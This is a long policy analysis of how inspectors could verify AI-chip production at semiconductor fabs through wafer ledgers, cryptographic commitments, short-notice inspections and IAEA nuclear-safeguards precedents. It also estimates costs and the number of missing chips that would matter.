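Sensors on the machines look the most useful for a wafer ledger. The long production process makes sealing carriers impractical, but it gives sensors many chances to detect a wafer that isn't in the ledger. Suppose a wafer visits machines with sensors 30 times, and each visit has only a 10% chance of producing a reading of its code. If the failures are independent, the chance that all the sensors miss the wafer is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

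However, the failures might not be random. An operator could send its secret wafers through one machine whose sensor it had learned to fool, perhaps by replaying old data. Göttsche and Glaser consider trust in the sensors and their data one of the main challenges of remote monitoring. Meters on the power supply would be harder to fool this way, but far less precise. Ten extra wafers would be only 0.1% of a month's starts, and ordinary changes in the product mix could easily change electricity use by more than that.

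If the building itself is the container, checking its layout matters more. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants during and after construction, comparing them with the floor plans the state supplied. Baker describes inspectors using simple measuring tools, satellite images and sometimes equipment that detects altered walls or nearby underground rooms. A fab's inspectors would look for extra doors, service passages wide enough for a carrier, and rooms missing from the plan. They would have to return whenever the operator rearranged the fab's tools.

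Undeclared machines should be easier to find than dies, because they are large and a fab has far fewer of them. Inspectors would walk through the plant with a list of the declared machines and ask about any that weren't on it. They could also compare the list with the toolmakers' sales records.

Procurement monitoring means collecting sales records from the fab's suppliers. If wafer suppliers reported delivering 10,500 blanks but the fab logged only 10,000 into its store, inspectors would ask about the other 500. This check depends on the suppliers' honesty, so it would be weaker if they belonged to the same state or company group as the fab.

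Baker suggests that chips awaiting destruction could instead be stored until they are obsolete. That might suit old chips from a data centre, but it would work poorly for a fab's rejects, because any working dies among them would be new and the operator could get at them for years.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against an attempt to hold and use many AI chips at undeclared sites. He estimates that some of these layers could each detect at least 90% of attempts, but nobody has tested his estimates in a fab. The layers would also detect fewer attempts together if they shared a weakness. Three independent checks that each catch 70% of attempts would together catch about 97%. If all three relied on the same falsified list of wafer codes, they might catch no more than one would alone.

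### Declaring first and inspecting later

An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can correct its books before they arrive. The IAEA addresses this at some plants with mailbox declarations. The operator regularly records its stock and movements in a form it can't change later, and keeps items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the declarations with what is there. Baker proposes a similar minimum holding period for data centres and chip stores, so that operators can't always claim to have just shipped the chips inspectors ask to see.

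A chipmaker might not want to give inspectors a daily list of every wafer. Göttsche and Glaser include a scheme by Sébastien Philippe, developed for warheads, that lets a state commit to a list without revealing it. The state uses a mathematical function to turn each entry into a string of characters called a hash, and gives the inspectors only the hashes. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the entry, or find a different entry that produces the same hash.

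In a fab, each entry might give a carrier's number, the codes of its wafers, their product type and their location. The operator would also add a long random number to each entry, because wafer codes are short enough to guess by trying every combination. On a visit, inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would reveal the entries behind them. The inspectors would recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the entries, then find the wafers.

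The operator can still put a false entry in the hashed list, but must do so before knowing which entries inspectors will check. If the list records a carrier of AI wafers as phone-chip wafers, the operator cannot correct the entry when inspectors arrive, and the inspectors can see the pattern on the wafers as soon as they open the carrier.

The holding period determines how likely they are to arrive in time. If the example fab had to keep finished wafers for seven days before shipping, it would have about 2,240 of them in store, or 90 carriers. Suppose that inspectors visit on two random days in each 30-day month and check every carrier. The chance that at least one visit falls within a particular carrier's seven days is:

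1 − (23/30)² ≈ 41%

An operator who mislabelled one carrier a month would have a 99.8% chance of being caught within a year. If wafers stayed in the store for one day instead of a week, the chance would be 7% for each carrier and 56% over the year. The week's delay makes each visit more useful, but it would slow the chipmaker's deliveries.

Inspectors also have to visit with little warning. Under the Additional Protocol, states agree to admit IAEA inspectors to some sites within two hours, down from 24, according to Baker. Two hours is plenty of time to move 90 carriers. Philippe's scheme therefore includes a stand-down: once inspectors choose a site, nothing there may move. A fab could freeze its store of finished wafers for a few hours without much trouble, but freezing the production line would be far more disruptive.

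### When monitoring stops

The closest precedent for counting factory-made parts is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iran enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form at very high speed. The deal limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, so inspectors needed to know whether it was building more. They concentrated on two parts that are difficult to make, the rotor tube (the spinning cylinder) and the bellows (a flexible joint between rotor sections).

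Iran had to declare all its rotor tubes and bellows. The IAEA could verify the stock by counting and numbering the parts, and could monitor the machines that made them. This went beyond ordinary nuclear safeguards, since the parts contain no nuclear material. A fab ledger would similarly require numbered items, a declared stock and monitoring of the production equipment.

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops. Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the footage, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. In June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access. The agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran was still making them.

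The IAEA knows more about Iran's uranium, which it continued to verify until Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It estimated that Iran had about 9,900 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 441 kg enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA can no longer say where this material is. It stopped all verification in Iran again after further attacks in February 2026, and by early June it had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency called for urgent action on its "loss of continuity of knowledge" at the damaged sites, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*.

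Equipment can sometimes substitute for absent inspectors. The IAEA says remote data collection, unattended sensors and surveillance have helped it maintain continuity of knowledge at Ukrainian plants that its staff have had difficulty reaching during the war. But an operator or a government can switch the equipment off, as Iran did.

Inspectors who lose sight of a sealed store can recount its contents and compare the result with their earlier count, but they have no earlier count for parts made while they couldn't monitor production. If inspectors returned to Iran's workshops, they could number every rotor tube Iran showed them, but they would not know how many it had made since 2021 and stored elsewhere.

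This uncertainty would grow much faster at a fab. The example fab makes about 345,600 good dies a month, so a six-month gap would leave about two million dies without independent records. Inspectors could use suppliers' deliveries of blank wafers to set an upper limit on production. If the fab had received 60,000 blanks in those six months, with 60 die sites on each, it could have made at most 3.6 million dies, or about 2.2 million good ones at a 60% yield. Inspectors could not narrow the range much further without relying on the operator's own figures for yield and scrap.

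## Could a chipmaker open its records without giving away its process, and what would it cost?

A ledger of wafers and dies needs only a small part of what a fab records, but that part includes yield and scrap, which are among the figures a chipmaker least wants outsiders to see. Rivals could also use them to work out more than the ledger records.

### What each entry gives away

| Record | What an outsider could work out | Does the balance need it? |
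|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and finished wafers | How busy the fab is and how fast it is growing | Yes |
| Work in progress | How long a wafer spends on the line | Yes |
| Scrapped wafers | Line yield, and when the fab had trouble | Yes |
| Good and reject dies | Die yield and defect density | Yes |
| Product type | How much each customer ordered | Only the number of die sites and whether the agreement controls the design |
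| Wafer maps | Where dies fail, which may point to a faulty tool | Only for wafers that inspectors sample |
| Tool histories | The order of the process steps | Only for missing wafers |
| Recipes | How to carry out each step | No |

A recipe is the list of settings, such as temperature, gas flow and time, that a tool uses for one step. Recipes contain much of a chipmaker's know-how, but inspectors don't need them, because the number of wafers leaving a furnace doesn't depend on its temperature.

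Yield is much harder to leave out. Under the simple defect model, anyone who knows a die's yield and area can calculate the defect density:

D = −ln(Y) / A

For an 814 mm² die with a 60% yield, the defect density D is about 0.063 fatal defects per square centimetre. A rival could then estimate that a 1 cm² chip made on the same process would have a yield of about 94%. The entry for one AI processor would therefore let rivals estimate the yields of the fab's other chips on that process.

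Leaving rejects out of the reports wouldn't hide a fab's yield. The agreement exists to count good dies, and anyone who also knows the number of finished wafers and the die sites on each can calculate the yield. Inspectors will learn it, but they could tell other governments only how many good dies a country had made and whether its books balanced. A combined total for several fabs would hide each fab's yield, though it would hide little in a country with only one or two advanced fabs.

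A safeguards protocol published by the UK Government (2024) already requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Krawec notes that states' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and suggests that companies would be more willing to list their AI hardware if their declarations were confidential too.

### The centrifuge precedent

Uranium enrichment plants had a similar problem. They pass uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, in a cascade hall. Inspectors need to see inside the hall because an operator could rearrange the pipes of a plant that makes reactor fuel to make highly enriched uranium for a bomb. But the centrifuge design is commercially valuable and would help anyone who wanted to build a secret enrichment plant.

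*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that governments and inspectorates disagreed about access for more than a decade. The project itself produced the IAEA's first model approach for centrifuge plants in the early 1980s. Although the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands had a joint enrichment programme, they struggled throughout the project's first year to form a common position. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the IAEA for the plant at Almelo.

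The compromise was limited-frequency unannounced access. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked. Inspectors enter the cascade hall 4 to 14 times a year, typically within two hours of giving notice. They look for unreported equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, and for cascades connected in series. They can also take radiation measurements and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium.

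Inspectors don't need to see the rotors or bearings, which the centrifuge housings hide. Operators and national authorities generally don't allow cameras in the centrifuge hall. Inspectors instead compare what they see with reference photographs. The albums stay at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authority have sealed.

The IAEA describes further options in its guide for designers of enrichment plants. An operator can set a fixed inspection route that lets inspectors see the pipes but not the sensitive technology. A state can also draw a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors account for what enters and leaves it.

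Much of this would work in a fab. The production line could be one of these special areas, since it is already a single balance area in the ledger. If the operator covered or switched off the tools' screens, inspectors could walk an agreed route and look for undeclared tools and doors without seeing any recipes. They could also take carriers from the line and read the wafer codes.

Slow production would help inspectors. A wafer in the worked example spends about 90 days on the line. If inspectors visit four times a year on random days, there is a 68% chance that at least one visit falls within those 90 days. With 14 visits a year, the chance is 98%, so few undeclared wafers could pass through between visits. Inspectors would still have to choose the right carrier to find one.

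However, a fab can cheat without changing anything that inspectors would see while walking through it. Making highly enriched uranium requires different pipework or leaves traces on surfaces, whereas a fab that understates its yield looks the same as one that reports it correctly. A fab's accounts are also sensitive in themselves, while an enrichment plant's main secrets are in its machines and its accounts mostly list weights and enrichments of uranium. The Hexapartite approach is therefore a better guide to letting inspectors into a fab than to letting them read its records.

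### Fixing records now and opening them later

For its accounting records, a fab could use cryptographic commitments, such as the hashed carrier lists described earlier. If the fab committed separately to each field in a wafer's record, it could later reveal the wafer's code and status while keeping the customer and tool history secret. It could reveal the full history for only the ten missing wafers.

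Some commitments also allow inspectors to do arithmetic with hidden numbers. In a Pedersen commitment, a standard cryptographic tool, the fab hides a number x by choosing a random number r and publishing:

C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values, in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly find another pair of numbers that gives the same C. Multiplying two commitments produces a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside them, and dividing produces a commitment to the difference. The fab could therefore publish one for each term in the balance equation, and inspectors would calculate:

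C(MUF) = C(PB) × C(X) ÷ (C(Y) × C(PE))

The fab would then open only the result. In the worked month, inspectors would learn that ten wafers were missing, but not that there were 30,000 in progress or that the fab had scrapped 250. (The fab would also have to prove that none of the hidden numbers was negative, which other standard methods allow.)

This shows only that the fab's numbers add up. An operator who scrapped 250 wafers but committed to 260 would have a MUF of zero. Inspectors would still have to examine real wafers and dies, and they would learn something from each one. In the earlier example, they checked 205 film frames for stolen dies. Those frames hold 12,300 die sites, enough to estimate the month's yield to within about one percentage point. Cryptography could keep the yield from other governments, but not from the inspectors who check the rejects.

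The fab could at least control what those inspectors take away. The inspectors could read the opened entries on a computer that never leaves the site and take out only results that both sides had agreed to release. Any files they needed again could stay at the fab under joint seal, like the photographs of the cascade halls.

### Testing the operator's own records

An operator could commit to a false record, because it controls the manufacturing execution system and could edit its records or run a second copy for undeclared wafers. A digital signature would show which computer had sent a record and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the record matched a real wafer.

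Nuclear inspectors don't assume operators' data is honest. The IAEA lists false measurement reports, badly calibrated instruments and tampering with its own equipment among the ways an operator might hide a diversion at an enrichment plant. The agency still relies on the operator's scales because they are far more accurate than anything inspectors can carry. Durst and colleagues put the accuracy of an operator's scale at about 0.01% of the total weight, compared with 1% to 5% for inspectors' portable equipment. Inspectors therefore watch the operator calibrate the scale and can test it with check weights they keep under seal. At some new plants, the IAEA has proposed taking its own signal directly from the instrument.

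Fab inspectors would rely less on the operator's instruments. A wafer-code reader either reads a code or fails, so inspectors could install their own at both ends of the production line without losing accuracy. Each reader would sit in a sealed housing and sign its data before sending it over any network the fab controls. Inspectors could test a reader with wafers whose codes the operator didn't know, much as they would test a scale with a known weight. The readers would record only codes and times, revealing much less about the process than a sensor inside a tool.

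Inspectors would also need to check for borrowed wafers. The IAEA checks that an operator hasn't filled a gap in its stock with nuclear material from another plant. A company with several fabs could similarly hide a shortage at one by bringing in wafers from another on the day of a count. Reading the wafers' codes would expose this unless someone had copied the missing wafers' codes onto the borrowed ones. In that case, inspectors would have to count the wafers at both fabs at the same time.

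The fab's records also have to match those of its suppliers and packagers. Each firm could send its list of wafer codes only to the inspectors, which would keep one company's customers secret from another. If a packager received a code that the fab never recorded as finished, the fab would have made a wafer it didn't declare.

According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA may ask for extra checks at an enrichment plant when the difference between shippers' and receivers' figures approaches 75 kg of uranium-235. In a fab, a single unmatched code would be enough to justify questions. But these comparisons provide no information about yield unless an independent company tests the wafers, because otherwise no outside firm has a record of the rejects.

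### Does more assurance mean more exposure?

Every additional check gives inspectors more data, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this can make an agreement harder to reach. Its example is a US-China deal to declare large AI training runs, but most of the argument also applies to fabs.

Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state worries about what its rival could infer from the data, so it shares less. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis software makes this worse because it can extract more from the same data, including data that a rival has stored for years.

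He compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive inspections.

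Opening a fab's records would reveal strategic as well as commercial information. Monthly figures for wafer starts and yield at a Chinese fab would show the US government how well its export controls were working. The same figures from fabs that supply American companies would show China how quickly the US could add computing power. Either government might accept some uncertainty about the other's production to keep its own figures secret.

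Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think this settles the question for a whole agreement.

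*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is also about data centres, is more optimistic. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Some would rely on security features in the chips, or on monitoring devices that both sides had vetted. Software would analyse the data confidentially, so that inspectors could learn whether a declaration was true without seeing the AI model or code. The other layers would be national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

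Researchers have outlined plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but they warn that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until much more research has been done. The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner. A whistleblower at a fab could report that wafers had left without being recorded, and still reveal nothing about the recipes.

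Baker argues in earlier work that governments have accepted serious exposure when they thought an agreement was worth it. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

For fabs, the privacy-preserving approach seems most convincing for recipes, because inspectors don't need them to count wafers. It is less convincing for yield and production volumes, which inspectors have to verify. An agreement can limit who sees those figures, but each government would still have to trust the inspectorate not to leak them to its rival. Daley doesn't accept such trust as a substitute for technical security.

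### What inspections would cost

Baker gives rough cost estimates for checking AI chips, based mainly on the IAEA's workload. The agency carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. At a large nuclear plant, verifying the physical inventory can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days.

On these figures, fabs would need few inspectors. Monthly visits to 20 advanced fabs would add up to 240 inspections a year, about 8% of the IAEA's total. If a full yearly stocktaking at each fab took as many inspector-days as one at a large nuclear plant, the 20 fabs would need 1,400 to 2,800 inspector-days a year. That is about 7 to 14 full-time inspectors, assuming each works 200 days a year. Laboratory staff, equipment and the retesting of rejects would add to the cost.

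Baker also estimates how many finished AI chips inspectors would have to examine, wherever the chips were. He assumes a world stock of 2.5 billion, far more than existed when he wrote, and that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them running for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if the violation used 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it used 10,000.

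The estimate depends heavily on the assumed stock. With Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the same calculation gives only about 460 to 4,600. Neither range applies directly to a fab, where inspectors would mostly check wafers and rejects. If they retested 400 rejects a month at each of 20 fabs, as in the earlier example, they would test 96,000 dies a year.

Baker compares his range with the 25,000 seals and roughly 140,000 other items that he estimates the IAEA checks each year. The top of his range is about 3.5 times that total. He also estimates that if nuclear plants lose two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002% of the world's economic output. For AI chips he gets 0.006%, using assumptions chosen to overstate the cost. He calls all these estimates extremely rough.

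They also depend on inspectors being able to verify a fab's output without stopping production, for example by monitoring what enters and leaves the machines. Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. The example fab finishes about 320 wafers a day, so it would lose roughly 81,000 to 161,000 good dies in a stoppage of 7 to 14 days. The full cost would be greater, because some process steps have to follow one another within hours, and wafers that wait too long may need rework or become scrap. Engineers would also have to check many tools before restarting them.

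Stopping the fab would also help less than stopping many nuclear plants, because a fab has no unmeasured powder or solution to clean out of its equipment. If an inspector needed five minutes to read each carrier, reading all 1,200 on the line would take 100 hours of work, and ten inspectors could finish in two days while the fab kept running.

Enrichment plants provide a precedent for this too. The IAEA acknowledges that stopping a centrifuge plant to take stock is uneconomic once it is running steadily. Inspectors can instead watch staff replace the cylinders connected to the process with already verified ones, then check the cylinders that were removed. Durst and colleagues say inspectors track the cylinders with temporary cameras during these counts.

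Building the system into a new fab would be cheaper than adding it later. The IAEA advises designers of nuclear plants to plan early for the agency's cables, power supplies and monitoring equipment, because fitting them afterwards can be difficult and expensive. An agreement that covered existing fabs would need to include funding for that extra work and a schedule that didn't interrupt production.

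A more immediate obstacle is that nobody has the authority to demand the records. Krawec rates the AI equivalents of IAEA tools on their technical, institutional and political feasibility, and on how soon they could be ready. A public database of open-source information gets a high rating, and voluntary reporting by AI developers gets a medium one. Krawec considers a required list of the hardware in a data centre a sound idea, but gives it a low rating for now because it would need a central verification body with the power to compel companies to report.

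A fab ledger would need the same kind of body, and Scher and Thiergart assumed the political will to create one when they rated fab inspections highly feasible. Baker suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. A chip agreement could begin with wafer counts at a few fabs and add the more sensitive yield data later, but inspectors could not verify the number of good dies until then.

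## How many missing chips would matter, and how soon must they be missed?

The ten wafers missing in the example month could be a clerical error or the start of a hidden stockpile. How hard inspectors should look for them depends on how many chips it would take to break an agreement and how soon those chips could be running. Nuclear inspectors have fixed figures for both. An agreement on AI chips would have to set its own figures and keep revising them.

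### Where 8 kg and 25 kg come from

A nuclear explosion needs enough material for a chain reaction to sustain itself. This critical mass depends on the metal, its density and shape, and what surrounds it. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA sets its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg, which allows for the material a state would unavoidably lose while converting the plutonium and making the parts. The agency warns against reading this figure as a critical mass.

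For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg, because a state would have to enrich it further and would leave some of the uranium-235 behind.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
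| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times in the last column assume the worst case, in which the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The times exclude moving the material and final assembly. The IAEA uses them to work out how soon inspectors must notice a loss, and plans its visits accordingly.

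A state might take a significant quantity all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts that add up to that quantity over a balance period (protracted diversion). Interim checks of the stock can reveal an abrupt diversion, but a protracted one may show up only when the operator closes the balance.

These figures are partly conventions, because a skilled bomb designer needs less plutonium than a beginner. But the physics behind them doesn't change, so 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

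### Chips have no critical mass

A few AI chips can do much of the same arithmetic as a large cluster, only far more slowly. Several proposals therefore limit the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The number of chips needed to reach a limit is:

N = C / (s × u × t)

C is the limit, s is the rated speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the running time. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If u is 50%, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

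Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with such a ceiling, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 390 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 3,900 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 390,000 |

The number of missing chips that would matter therefore varies by a factor of 1,000 depending on the treaty governments sign, and by another factor of 12 depending on how long a cheater is willing to wait.

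How many missing chips would matter also depends on the type of chip. To convert other chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. By that measure, an Nvidia B200 equals about 2.3 H100s. In the sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.77. Nvidia's H20, a version cut down for the Chinese market, equals only 0.15, although its processor die takes up as much of a wafer as an H100's. A ledger that counts dies would record an H20 and an H100 as equal, so the agreement would also need a table of conversion factors. Those factors are based on specifications, and real performance can differ.

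Better algorithms change the quantity again, because they let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low, slightly below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. They also let the parties change the limit later. Suppose that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year (an invented rate). After three years, an agreement that had set the significant quantity at 80,000 chips would have to lower it to 10,000, because 10,000 hidden chips could then do what would have taken 80,000 at the start.

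### From thresholds to wafers

Scher and colleagues would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, the smallest figure anyone has proposed. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²², the level above which a training run would need approval.

A cluster just above that limit and outside a monitored site would break the rules but pose little danger by itself. The limit is closer to the small amounts of nuclear material for which a state can ask the IAEA for an exemption than to a significant quantity.

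A larger figure could be based on the size of cluster that a state might hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one open study they rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They think an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger number would be difficult.

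The next table converts these figures into wafers. It uses 36 good dies per wafer for the Nvidia chips, as in the worked month. It assumes 32 for the Ascend 910C, based on 80 die sites per wafer and a 40% yield. The B200 and the 910C each need two dies.

| Missing computing power | Wafers of H100 dies | Wafers of B200 dies | Wafers of Ascend 910C dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 1.3 |
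| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 278 | 240 | 810 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2,780 | 2,400 | 8,100 |

For H100s, the two larger losses equal 2.8% and 28% of the 10,000 wafers that the example fab starts in a month. Matching the same computing performance with B200s would take slightly fewer wafers, because each B200 die is a little faster than an H100 die. But if the agreement counted physical chips, 10,000 B200s would need 20,000 good dies, or 556 wafers, and 100,000 would need 5,560. The drafters would therefore have to specify whether the limit refers to computing performance or physical chips.

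A significant quantity for chips would also have to allow for losses in packaging, as the IAEA allows for losses in making bomb parts. If a quarter of packages failed, a cheat would need about 13,300 good H100 dies to end up with 10,000 working chips. The significant quantity would then be 10,000 finished chips or 370 finished wafers, up from 278 wafers if packaging losses were ignored.

A ledger could meet the 16-chip standard only if it were exact. The ten missing wafers would have yielded about 360 good dies, more than 22 times the limit, so inspectors would have to trace every missing wafer. They could conceivably do this on the production line by counting wafers and matching their codes. Tracing dies that the operator calls rejects would be much harder.

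Relative to yearly throughput, the 10,000-chip standard is looser than the nuclear one. It equals 0.24% of the example fab's yearly output of good dies, while one significant quantity is 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through a large reprocessing plant in a year. But 10,000 dies is only about half the smallest monthly loss that inspectors could reliably detect from yield figures alone, so they would have to count, retest or destroy the rejects to meet the standard.

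Inspectors should apply any such standard to the total loss, not to the size of a single hidden site. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could train a model across many clusters of 5,000 chips, each of which a state could probably hide. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for data centres. The computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years and look much the same from above.

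### What the public count leaves out

The only worldwide figures to compare with these thresholds are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips includes about 4.5 million that it hasn't traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different because old or weak chips count for less than one H100-equivalent and new ones for more.

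Company statements can be equally confusing because they may count dies as chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains that he was counting dies. Each chip has two, so the number of chips was 3 million.

The total is also out of date, because Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would have reached nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Not all of them would be working, because chips take time to install. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay on Epoch AI's figures, estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were operating then, assuming a three-month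 lag.

A million H100-equivalents, about three months of the example fab's output, would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000. But treating this gap as material unaccounted for (MUF) would be wrong.

Calculating material unaccounted for (MUF) requires a physical count, and nobody has counted the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates sales, largely from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the largest owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, the remainder goes into a category called "Other". Most of these chips may be in the data centres of smaller companies that nobody has studied. The size of this category reflects missing information about ownership, so better research could shrink it even if no lost chips were found.

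Errors in the total could also produce a gap of this size. If Epoch AI overestimated sales by 5%, a million of the H100-equivalents it counted never existed. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end. The total should be less uncertain than its parts because some errors cancel, but a 5% error would not be surprising.

Tracing a chip to an owner doesn't reveal where it is, either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. An owner on the list could have moved some of its chips to a hidden site, so a million isn't a firm upper limit on what a state could hide.

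### Estimates of Chinese output

Chinese production is harder to estimate because Huawei publishes little about it. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts and calls its error ranges "relatively unprincipled". For the first quarter of 2024, it estimates 12,500 Ascend 910Cs, with a range of 6,250 to 25,000.

Forecasts for 2026 vary almost as much. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* cites a Bloomberg report whose sources expected 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all types, including dies already in stock. If every chip used two dies, 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 chips.

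By July 2026, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed the report in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which says 750,000 of the chips would be the new Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives the same number for one version of the 950, the 950PR.

The forecasts differ by 700,000 chips, though Huawei may have raised its plans between the two reports, and some of the chips may use a single die. Even if each chip were worth only half an H100, the difference would equal 350,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than three hidden clusters of 100,000 each. Inspectors can't use outside estimates of this kind to determine whether a fab has under-reported its output by an amount that matters.

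Estimates of the total computing power available to China also disagree. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million from adding up supplies and 2.8 million from estimating demand. Part of the difference is that ChinaTalk's supply figure includes smuggled chips and computing rented from Western cloud companies, and Epoch AI's includes neither.

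A fixed threshold would also become a smaller share of output as China builds more fabs. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, Chinese chipmakers made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 and plan to make more than 500,000 a month by 2030. The 810 wafers of Ascend dies in the earlier table would fall from 2.7% of a month's production to less than 0.2%. Inspectors who match wafer codes would only need more time, but those who rely on totals from suppliers or power meters would find a loss of that size much harder to detect.

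### How long inspectors would have

Stolen wafers take longer to become useful than stolen plutonium metal. A wafer in the worked month spends about 90 days on the production line, and we assume another 30 days for testing, dicing and packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that installing delivered chips and bringing a cluster into operation can take weeks or months, so we assume 14 to 90 days for this step.

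| What goes missing | Time until it could run in a cluster |
|---|---|
| A wafer at the start of the line | 4½–7 months |
| A finished wafer | 6 weeks–4 months |
| A packaged chip | 2 weeks–3 months |

The short end of each range follows the IAEA's practice of assuming the worst, which here means that the cheating state already has a building with power and cooling, servers ready for the chips, and a secret packaging line with a supply of high-bandwidth memory. Few states could arrange all of that, so the true times would usually be longer.

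A monthly balance would be quick enough for most losses on the production line. If someone removed a wafer the day after a count, inspectors would notice the gap about 30 days later. But if the state had another 30 days to send its report, as it does for changes in nuclear stocks, inspectors might not hear of the loss for two months. By then, chips from a finished wafer could already be running in a cluster. Inspectors would therefore need to see the counts of finished wafers directly and check packaged chips every week or two. The IAEA likewise allows less time to detect the loss of plutonium metal than of spent fuel, because the metal can be turned into a weapon sooner.

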